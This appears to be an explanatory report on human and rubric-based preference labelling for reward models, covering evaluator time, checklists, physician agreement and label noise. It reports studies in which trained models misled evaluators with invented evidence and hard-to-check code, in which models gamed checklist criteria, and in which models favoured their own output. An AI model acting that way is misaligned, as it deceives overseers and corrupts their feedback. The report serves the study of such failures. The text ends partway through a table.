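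The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. They had too few human judgments of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked code. All three models were barely more accurate after training, but people approved of their output more often.

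| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In one case the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. They put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

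The trained models were better at avoiding visible faults. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer might contradict itself halfway through. Afterwards it argued consistently, using selective or invented evidence, such as statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but usually failed the first test a student tried.

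Wen and colleagues also trained models using the correctness of the answer as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the misleading answers came from the earlier reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The study used small models and gave evaluators only three minutes. A person reading at 250 words a minute would need about 15 minutes for one passage, so the evaluators could only search it for relevant parts. Annotators with an hour would presumably do better, but the volunteers in 2021 and the crowd workers in 2023 typically spent no more than three minutes on a pair.

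### Professional comparisons in 2025 and 2026

More recent evaluations give judges much more time. GDPval covers 44 occupations, and its tasks would take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, people from the relevant occupation ranked finished work by models and by human experts without being told who had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

These graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, slightly less often than the OpenAI researchers who compared short summaries in 2020. The prompts spelled out the full context, so vague prompts probably explain little of the disagreement. The graders considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, and professionals can weigh these differently. Agreement also depends on how close the two pieces of work are in quality, so the 71% figure doesn't show that the extra time was wasted.

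The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

The research group Epoch AI instead compares models' work with the standard it expects of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

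In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports on a second round, held in November, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but when people read the work carefully and graded it by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

The models also rated their own output above better human work, so a developer who used them as annotators on these tasks would have collected labels that favoured the weaker piece. The human work was better by one organisation's standard, and another employer might have graded some of the work differently. Such differences matter more when judging a graphic than a wrong number in a report.

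### When the expert's answer is wrong

Expert reference answers can fail too. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists contributed 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a known answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search.

The model's score was lower at first because the team had marked several more of its answers wrong. When the team went back to the experts who had supplied the solutions, the experts found subtle errors in their own work. After they corrected these errors, the model's answer was right in every case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) likewise reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in the field.

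The errors were found because each problem ended in a number or a short list of numbers, so a mismatch was obvious and somebody investigated it. If an expert comparing long answers prefers the wrong explanation, the preference label looks like any other. Even with numeric answers, checking only the mismatches misses cases where the model and the expert make the same mistake.

When an annotator fails a gold question on a difficult subject, the annotator may be right and the expert who wrote the question may be wrong. Before using such a question, a developer could have a strong model and a second expert answer it independently, then recheck the question if the answers differ.

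### More time, sources, smaller questions and AI help

More time makes checking possible. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people without a time limit, so people can answer such questions well if they can read the whole passage. But none of these studies gave the same annotators different amounts of time, so they don't measure how much an extra ten minutes would improve accuracy.

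A model can become more misleading even when its training labels come from people with no time limit, as happened with the judgments of arguments in the first row of the table above. The reward model only approximated those people's judgments, and it may have learned their preference for good arguments better than their attention to factual accuracy.

Cost is the main obstacle. Three judgements of one hour each on 40,000 pairs would take 120,000 hours. At $20 an hour, this would cost $2.4 million, compared with about $105,000 for the same number of story judgements at the same rate. Most lawyers and engineers charge more than that.

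Sources help only if annotators use them and the sources cover the answer. Xu and colleagues point out that WebGPT's annotators mostly checked whether the supplied documents supported a statement, which left much of an answer unchecked. *LFQA-E* (2024), a test set for methods of judging long answers, used a stricter procedure. Annotators with relevant training picked out the key information in a reference answer, then looked for it in each response. They had to reach 90% consistency on 35 trial records before they began.

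Annotators who compare responses with a reference don't need to know the whole subject, and a confident tone influences them less. But the label then measures how well a response matches the reference, so a response that corrects a mistake in the reference will lose. GPT-6 Astra's correct physics answers initially lost for this reason.

Smaller questions can make a long answer easier to judge. Xu and colleagues recommend separate judgements of accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding instead of one overall preference. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) collected both kinds of judgement on research reports from a pool of five experts, whose agreement on the overall ranking was 55.0%. In the separate tasks, the experts marked irrelevant passages, rated whether a report covered everything they expected, and checked its citations.

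Asking about accuracy separately is not enough. The crowd workers missed most of the errors in assertive text even though they were asked directly about factual errors. Hosking and colleagues also showed workers some responses written for a different prompt. These deserved lower marks for relevance and for consistency with the request, but workers also rated them as less factual and more self-contradictory. A poor general impression probably affected ratings that should not have depended on it.

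Splitting an answer into individual claims gives the annotator specific statements to look up. If an answer makes 20 claims and three are false, an annotator who checks five at random has a 60% chance of finding at least one false claim, and one who checks ten has an 89% chance. Checking a sample takes less work than checking every claim, but it could miss a single dangerous error, so it makes sense to check the most important claims first.

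Claim checks can't find what an answer leaves out, such as genetics in the answer about baldness. Even with these checks, a developer still has to decide how to weigh a missing cause against a false one, either through an expert's overall choice or through the weights in a rubric.

AI help could make up for annotators' lack of time and knowledge. Wen and colleagues note that a model can break up the task, write tests for a program, criticise an answer, or debate another model in front of the annotator. They also warn that few of these methods had been tested on subtle, misleading errors. A persuasive but mistaken AI critic could mislead annotators just as the persuasive answers did.

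Letting a model make the choice itself is riskier. GDPval's automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, only five points below the rate at which they agreed with one another, but that rate is not an upper limit on a grader's accuracy. Epoch also found that models favour their own output, which is another reason to have a person decide, particularly when the model would be judging text from its own family.

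The physics results suggest that an annotation tool could be safer if it pointed to a doubtful sentence, showed the passage that contradicts it, and left the decision to the annotator. The model's output gave the physics experts a specific reason to look again, and they resolved the question by redoing the calculation.

To test a tool that helps annotators check answers, a developer can take a carefully verified answer, change one fact without changing the tone, and count how many annotators notice the error with and without the tool. In an answer about training goldfish, the planted error could be the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory. The altered answer also makes a usable gold question, which is hard to write for a poem.

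## Checklists and rubrics: what written criteria capture and what they leave out

Checking an answer claim by claim replaces one hard judgement with many small ones. A developer can do the same for a whole response by listing in advance what a good one should contain. Annotators or a machine judge then answer narrow questions about each response instead of choosing the better of two.

Developers use three tools of this kind:

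- A generic checklist puts the same questions to every response, such as whether it is concise and whether its information is correct.
- A prompt-specific checklist turns one request into yes-or-no questions. For the moon poem, these would include whether it has eight lines.
- A weighted rubric also gives each criterion a number of points, so that a dangerous dose costs a medical answer more than a clumsy sentence does. Experts write the most expensive ones.

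### How a rubric produces a score

The usual score is the number of points a response earns divided by the maximum possible. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion *j*, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose a user asks why the First World War began in 1914, and a historian writes four criteria:

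| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how the assassination at Sarajevo set off the crisis | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Describes Germany's promise to support Austria-Hungary | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Explains how alliances drew in the other powers | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mentions the naval race between Britain and Germany | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Score | 28 | 100% | 93% |

Answer A covers the four points in four flat paragraphs. Answer B leaves out the naval race but explains why the same governments settled earlier Balkan crises without a general war, but not this one. Most historians would probably prefer B, yet A has the higher score. A developer who converted these scores to preference labels would record A as the better answer.

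The historian could add a criterion about earlier crises, but would probably think of it only after reading answer B, and the next good answer might contain a different insight that the rubric still doesn't cover.

### Checklists written for each prompt

The main evidence for written criteria comes from training models with them. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) produced checklists for 130,000 requests people had typed to chatbots. Small models first answered each request with varying success. A larger model then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100.

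The larger model scored both responses in a pair on every item 25 times, and the team averaged the scores. Where code could check an item, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, the program's result made up half of that item's score. The team treated the response with the higher weighted average as the better one. They kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer the better responses.

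The researchers repeated the training with other ways of picking the winner, including a leading reward model called Skywork and the same machine judge without a checklist. In the results below, the first three tests measure how well a model follows explicit requirements. The last two use ordinary requests and compare the model's answers with those of another model.

| How the team picked the better response | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
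|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Machine judge, overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved the model on all five tests. The comparison with the machine judge that had no checklist is the most informative, because the same model did the judging in both cases with a nearly identical prompt. Without the checklist, the judge sometimes failed badly. It gave 100 both to a perfect Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" and to a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave the jumble 0, although the accompanying program still gave the jumble 100.

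The paper's title overstates the results in the table. Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, the two tests of ordinary requests. The checklist's advantage was in following explicit requirements, which are what a checklist records. Skywork also predicted people's preferences better. On the harder chat pairs in RewardBench, it picked the better response 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the checklist.

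*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta, applies written criteria to the requests they suit best, those with many explicit instructions about tone, format, length and things to avoid. Experts supplied by Surge, whose founder dislikes using checklists to judge poems, wrote 1,645 prompts with up to 20 criteria each. The team avoided requests with an ambiguous purpose and kept only prompts on which a model had failed.

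A response passes only if a machine judge finds that it meets every criterion. GPT-5 had the highest average in late 2025, at 77.9%. All-or-nothing scoring makes small failure rates look large. If failures are independent, a model that meets each criterion 97% of the time will meet all of a set of eight only 78% of the time. He and colleagues then trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with rubrics from a model that had learned from the experts' examples, and its score rose by 6.7 percentage points.

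### Rubrics for medical answers

Medical questions are harder to turn into criteria because patients rarely say what a good answer must include. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had language models write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, guided by a reference answer. One question asked how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The two criteria with the most weight were using the right formula and recommending about 150 units, far less than the 780 the formula gives, while showing the steps had less weight.

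The team trained another small Qwen model on scores from a machine judge and tested it on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, for which physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. Rubrics gave up to a 31% relative improvement over training on an overall score from 1 to 10. A smaller experiment, which used part of HealthBench for training and the rest for testing, separates the possible causes:

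| What the machine judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone and a rubric alone each added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Some of the benefit credited to rubrics therefore comes from telling the judge the right answer. The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's, so a developer who already has good reference answers may not also need experts to write criteria.

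HealthBench somewhat favours rubric training because it is itself a collection of rubrics. But models that Gunjal and colleagues trained on science rubrics also improved by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, so the benefit isn't confined to tests scored with rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions beat either method alone.

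A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question, because it missed what each question required. The exact points assigned to each criterion mattered less. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional did not lower the HealthBench score (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them). In the best method overall, the judge read the criteria and gave the response a single score from 1 to 10 instead of using the scoring formula.

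### How often physicians agree that a response meets a criterion

Criteria reduce disagreement only if people agree on whether a response meets them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether responses met 34 widely used criteria. At least two physicians judged each pairing of a response and a criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairings. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote HealthBench's own analysis, which put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75% but evidently measured it differently.

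The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so two answering at random at that rate would agree on 65% of cases. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa just under 0.4. Students comparing whole chatbot responses reached 0.40 and experts comparing research reports reached 0.43, so breaking a medical answer into criteria did not produce noticeably better agreement. But the materials were different, and physicians might have agreed even less about which medical answer was better overall.

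Most of the variation in the physicians' answers (81.8%) depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between physicians for only 2.4%, so strict and lenient physicians are not the main problem. Removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians reduced the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.

Vague wording had a small effect on whether physicians disagreed. They were somewhat more likely to split on criteria with more evaluative language, as opposed to factual or procedural language, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Missing context mattered more, and a clearer criterion can't supply it. When a conversation left out information or was ambiguous, the odds of a split were two and a half times as high. Medical uncertainty, where the evidence itself is unsettled, made no difference.

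### Fourteen tests for short stories

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) bases its criteria for fiction on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which score a person's ideas for quantity, variety, originality and detail. A group of eight writers, writing students and writing teachers proposed 126 ways to judge these qualities in a story, and the researchers merged them into 14 yes-or-no tests. One test is whether the ending feels "natural and earned", and another is whether the story has turns that are "both surprising and appropriate".

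Ten other experts, including literary agents and writing professors, applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 more with the same plots and similar lengths. Three experts read each story without knowing its source and explained every answer in writing.

The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average and the AI stories 22.2%. The AI stories came from 2023 models, so we can't infer from this gap what current models can do. Whether experts can apply such tests consistently is a more lasting question. Their kappa averaged 0.41 across the 14 tests, which Chakrabarty and colleagues call moderate. The experts agreed better on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69.

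Both figures depend heavily on the mixture of stories. Imagine experts who ignore the individual story and answer yes at random, at the average rate for its source. On the subtext test, for example, they would say yes to 88.9% of the *New Yorker* stories and 2.8% of GPT-3.5's. They would still agree more than chance predicts, simply because the sources differ so much. The published pass rates are enough to work out their kappa:

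| Test | *New Yorker* stories that pass | AI stories that pass | Actual kappa | Kappa from source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has both surface meaning and subtext | 88.9% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gives readers an original idea | 75.0% | 10.2% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Has surprising and appropriate turns | 88.9% | 20.4% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Is original and free of clichés | 91.7% | 22.2% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
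| Forms a unified whole | 91.7% | 37.0% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Average of all 14 | 84.7% | 22.2% | 0.41 | 0.40 |

(The pass rates are shares of all the experts' answers.)

Nearly all the agreement therefore comes from differences between the four sources. On most tests, experts showed little sign of agreeing about which of the *New Yorker* stories passed, or which of Claude's. The clearest exception is the test of whether a story gives readers an original idea, on which experts agreed much more than the source explains. This fits poorly with the theory that vague criteria cause the most disagreement, since "original" sounds vaguer than "unified". Agreement on "surprising" was close to average.

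These tests could show that a 2023 chatbot wrote worse fiction than *New Yorker* writers such as Haruki Murakami, but so could the experts' own rankings, which put the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time. Developers collecting preference labels usually need to rank two responses from similar models, where the difference in quality is likely to be smaller.

On each test, experts failed some of the published stories. They judged only 64% to be original in form and only 61% to develop every character as fully as the story needed. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore count the tests a story passes instead of requiring it to pass all of them. If the tests were independent, an expert would pass a *New Yorker* story on all 14 only about 9% of the time, so AdvancedIF's all-or-nothing scoring would reject most of these stories.

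Turning a writer's judgement into a yes-or-no question can change its meaning. One expert said that an original piece "isn't cliche". GPT-4 rewrote this as a question about whether the story is original and "without any cliches". A grader who read that question strictly would fail a good story in which one character talks in clichés.

### What adding up points cannot express

A checklist can't rank two responses that both meet all its criteria. Both goldfish poems would pass a checklist that asked for a goldfish, an optimistic tone and some rhyme, but the parent and the poetry editor would still prefer different poems. Such ties become more common as models improve, so data companies pay people to find requests that current models fail to meet. This keeps the scores informative but moves the test towards unusual requests.

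The formula also assumes that each criterion's value doesn't depend on the rest of the response. Suppose a poem spoken by a goldfish repeats its first line halfway through. If the goldfish has forgotten saying it, the repetition is the best joke in the poem. Without that joke, the repetition looks careless. A fixed score for repetition can't be right in both cases, because it would have to be positive in the first and negative in the second.

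The rubric's writer could add a criterion for using repetition to show that the goldfish has forgotten, but only after thinking of the joke. Ten features make 45 possible pairs, and most are not worth a criterion. A judge who reads the criteria and then gives one overall score can consider such combinations, which may be part of why that method worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

Checklists also cover faults better than unexpected strengths. Viswanathan and colleagues define a requirement as anything whose absence makes a response fail, and derive their lists from what could go wrong in sample responses. A poem wouldn't fail for lacking the forgetful goldfish, so such a list gives the joke no points. Adding "is surprising" would give it some credit, but annotators would have to decide what counts as surprising, and their tastes could differ as much as before.

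Some criteria are wrong. One of the science questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". Four of the rubric's 24 positive points are for explaining how immulcifiers work. An answer that said the word doesn't exist could miss those points and score below one that confidently explained it. The reference answer was a single sentence about boric acid, which gave the model that wrote the rubric little basis for its other criteria.

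### Responses written to satisfy the list

Training adds another problem, because the model produces many responses and learns from those that score highest. In the first experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes wrote a general overview of the response instead of the response itself. The overview apparently satisfied enough checklist items to score well.

The team fixed this by adding one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight. The response had to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone. He et al. also found that models could exploit particular criteria, and added extra ones to discourage this. These fixes reintroduce a generic checklist, and a broad question about tone and relevance is close to the overall impression that the specific items were supposed to replace.

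Many criteria also encourage models to write more. If every item gives credit for mentioning something, adding a sentence can raise the score but never lower it. Checklists can offset this by also rewarding concision. One checklist, for a text about how dyspraxia affects fire-service commanders, includes items for covering several effects and for being concise and free of irrelevant information. Its author then has to decide how many extra facts justify a longer answer, and annotators disagree about the same trade-off when they compare whole answers.

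A model can learn to exploit even a sound criterion if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a machine judge wrongly credits 5% of the responses that fail a criterion. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each question during training. If all 16 failed that criterion and the judge's mistakes were independent, there would be a 56% chance that the judge wrongly credited at least one. Training would then make responses like that one more likely.

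### The people who write rubrics

Demand for expert criteria has created a large new kind of temporary work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average. More than 30 people in the industry described their work for Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. Some write a request, an ideal response and a detailed list of what makes the response ideal. Others grade those lists, or use them to grade chatbots.

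One advertisement sought an expert in the humour of young North American teenagers who could explain it in clear, logical language. Anyone writing a rubric for jokes needs both the expertise and the ability to explain it, but many people who can tell which joke is funnier couldn't write down why.

Workers told Dzieza that projects tended to demand more over time for less money. Katya, a former journalist, liked her first project, which involved writing requests, ideal answers and criteria. A later project was almost identical, except that she also had to find requests that the model failed to answer well, in the same time and for $8 less an hour. Chris, a television writer, turned off the time-tracking software while he read the instructions so that he would look faster, and he was not paid for that time.

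Working conditions can affect the quality of the rubrics. One retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to make her requests harder for them, then had another chatbot make the wording sound more human. The data companies forbid this because they are selling human expertise. We can't tell from one person's account how common this is, but it resembles what Veselovsky and colleagues found among crowd workers, even though her employer was paying for specialists and monitoring their screens.

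### Auditing criteria and auditing impressions

Supporters of written criteria can fairly reply that overall impressions are at least as flawed. An annotator who picks the better answer may be responding to its length or confident tone, and the label doesn't record this. A reader of the boric acid rubric can spot the word "immulcifiers" and delete the criterion, but nobody can find a similar mistake in a column of As and Bs. Asking annotators to write down their reasons helps, though they may give a respectable reason for a choice they made on other grounds.

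Criteria also let a developer trace the source of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas could connect disagreements between physicians to missing context because each physician had answered the same specific question about the same response. If the physicians had only chosen the better of two answers, it would have been harder to tell whether they disagreed about the facts, the tone or how urgently to send the patient to hospital.

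But a criterion can be open to inspection and still be wrong. The historian's four criteria are clear and relevant, and anyone can check them, yet the duller answer still ranks first. To correct that, somebody has to compare the scores with the judgement of a person who has read both answers, so developers who use rubrics still need some overall preferences.

One practical approach is to use criteria as a minimum standard and then compare the answers that meet it. In the history example, both answers explain the assassination, Germany's promise and the alliances, so both would meet the standard. A historian would then choose between them, and could prefer B without having to define insight in advance. For the goldfish poems, the checklist would contain only what the user had asked for. If a brilliant poem failed to meet one of those requests, as the haiku about moonlight would, the annotator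 could record both the failure and the preference, and the developer could decide which should count for more.

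## What flawed or divided labels do to the models trained on them

Expert annotators, longer reading times and audited rubrics cost money, which a developer recovers only if better labels produce better models. Some labelling mistakes do little harm. The harm depends largely on whether annotators err in different directions or in the same one.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Suppose readers prefer response A with probability *p*, but annotators record the wrong choice on a random share *e* of occasions. The chance that a label favours A is then

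$$p' = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p.$$

If *e* is 20%, a true preference of 70% appears as 62%. The more popular response still wins a majority as long as *e* is below 50%, so the order survives. But the lead is smaller:

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to detect the smaller lead as reliably.

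| Labels with random errors | A true 70% appears as | Labels needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 62% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 54% | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

Labels with 20% random errors are therefore a bargain if they cost less than about a third as much as perfect ones.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct a mistake that annotators share. If most annotators read quickly and choose a wrong answer because it sounds confident, more labels from them make the developer more certain that the wrong answer is better.

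*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this reasoning to annotators who work under the same conditions. If those conditions bias their choices in a consistent direction, a reward model is likely to learn the bias, because nothing in the labels distinguishes it from a real preference.

### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and trained two small reward models on the resulting data. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved when 16% of labels were reversed for one model and 33% for the other. The formula above predicts halving at about 25% for close pairs and earlier for lopsided ones, so both results are roughly what random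 error should produce.

Wu sees the stable accuracy as a warning, because a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the damage. Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The benefit shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and it disappeared at 50%. But Wu graded the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the test measures agreement with that model rather than what people would like.

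Which pairs were mislabeled mattered more than how many. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps removed nearly all of the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Annotators probably err most often on close pairs, so real mistakes may do more harm than the same number of random ones.

Wu also asked 50 people to compare responses and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the chosen one, and people noticed only 9% of these swaps. Many explained the merits of a response they had rejected. The original choices may still have been right, because the swaps came afterwards, but the written reasons that some projects collect are weak evidence that someone chose carefully.

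Other experiments find that reward models tolerate random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the training labels were random. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so this corresponds to an *e* of roughly 12.5%. Accuracy fell least on safety judgements and most on difficult chat and reasoning questions.

This tolerance doesn't extend to training on checkable answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error in the reference answers, and accuracy fell measurably when 20–30% of them were wrong. This is probably because each maths problem has its own answer, so correct labels on other problems can't make up for a wrong one, whereas a preference for clear writing recurs across thousands of pairs.

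### Which pairs to keep

Developers often remove disputed pairs, which raises kappa. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested how this affects a reward model. They used OpenAI's summary comparisons, some of which had many votes. All 22 annotators preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man, but they split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip.

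The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One had the highest agreement, one the lowest, one a deliberate mixture and one a random sample. The mixture gave the most accurate reward model and the low-agreement set the least accurate. They then compared each model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a correlation on which 1 means identical rankings:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
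|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Deliberate mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

A model trained on pairs that everyone agreed on learned to spot factual inconsistency, but it learned less about structure and which content mattered. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that such pairs are too easy, so the model learns only superficial lessons from them.

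The evidence for deliberately mixing pairs with different levels of agreement is weaker than the evidence against strict filtering. Averaged over the four qualities, the random sample did best (0.63, against 0.57 for both the mixture and the high-agreement set). The accuracy test also used randomly chosen pairs, which favours training sets with a similar range of agreement. A developer could reasonably drop pairs on which annotators split evenly, since these don't show which response is better, and keep those on which they split 70 to 30.

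Some pairs with weak preferences are mislabelled. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that training on the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse, and that reversing the suspect labels improved it.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs, many of them labelled by language models. Annotators checked a small part under a strict protocol. Language models then relabelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and reward models filtered the rest. This left 26 million pairs.

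In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. If the faults in the unchecked pairs had been purely random, the extra pairs should have helped at least a little.

Careful checking of the labels improved the model considerably. The starting model averaged 71.0 on the team's tests. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this by 0.4 points, which could be chance, since the three batches of data in this comparison already differed by up to 0.6. Giving annotators a description of what the user wanted and guidelines for the specific pair brought the gain to 1.1 points. The full protocol, which included search engines and language models as assistants, brought it to 3.2. Language models that relabelled the data without human examples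 added only 0.1.

The team also reversed the labels in the discarded pool and added those pairs back, which raised their best model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Bad labels can be useful because, under the formula for random error, a batch with 80% of its labels wrong contains as much information as one with 20% wrong, provided someone knows to reverse them.

Most of these tests concern correctness, safety and following instructions, so they provide little evidence about poems. Liu and colleagues cite parallel work in which more data improved judgements of objective quality but not of subjective preference.

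### Training on the split itself

A developer can also train on the share of annotators who chose each response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared this with majority labels on several datasets in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, with mixed results. With MultiPref, vote shares gave 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 75.9% for majority labels, but they gave 59.3% compared with 57.1% on a test built from ordinary users' preferences. With HelpSteer3, vote shares gave higher accuracy on both tests, by less than two points.

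A single score per response can't distinguish two poems that nobody cares about from two striking poems that divide readers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each response a mean and a spread, which should capture the difference. But Fang and colleagues point out that votes alone can't determine these values, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted votes unchanged.

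Their solution is to add two labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar for quality. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the bars, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on a standard bell curve that match the chances of clearing them, then

$$\text{spread} = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \text{mean} = \tau_1 + \text{spread} \times z_1.$$

If the low bar is at −1 and the high bar is at 1, a poem that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A poem that clears them 69% and 31% of the time has the same mean but twice the spread, so readers are more divided about it.

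With these extra labels, accuracy on RewardBench after training on MultiPref rose to between 78% and 82%. But the labels came from an existing reward model or from machine judges, not from people. A model with means and spreads but no extra labels reached only 73.2%, so most of the gain depended on them. The comparison did not include an ordinary reward model trained with the same extra labels, which would have shown how much the spreads contributed.

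The most relevant result for divided labels comes from reinforcement learning. Language models trained against a reward model based on majority labels soon got worse, while those trained against one based on vote shares held up better. Another reward model scored the outputs, so this is only indirect evidence that people would prefer the outputs of the models trained with vote shares.

### Creative writing without obvious errors

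Most tests of reward models include pairs in which one response is plainly wrong, which makes the better one easier to identify. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test set without such pairs. WritingPreferenceBench has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, from poems and scripts to advertisements and apology letters. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and the team filtered out those with obvious errors. Trained annotators then scored each response from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The team kept a pair if two of three annotators agreed on the winner, the scores differed by at least one point and the responses were similar in length.

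Standard reward models, which give a score directly, averaged 52.7%, and machine judges averaged 53.9%. The paper contrasts these figures with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning first. That is the score of the best such model in English, not an average:

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
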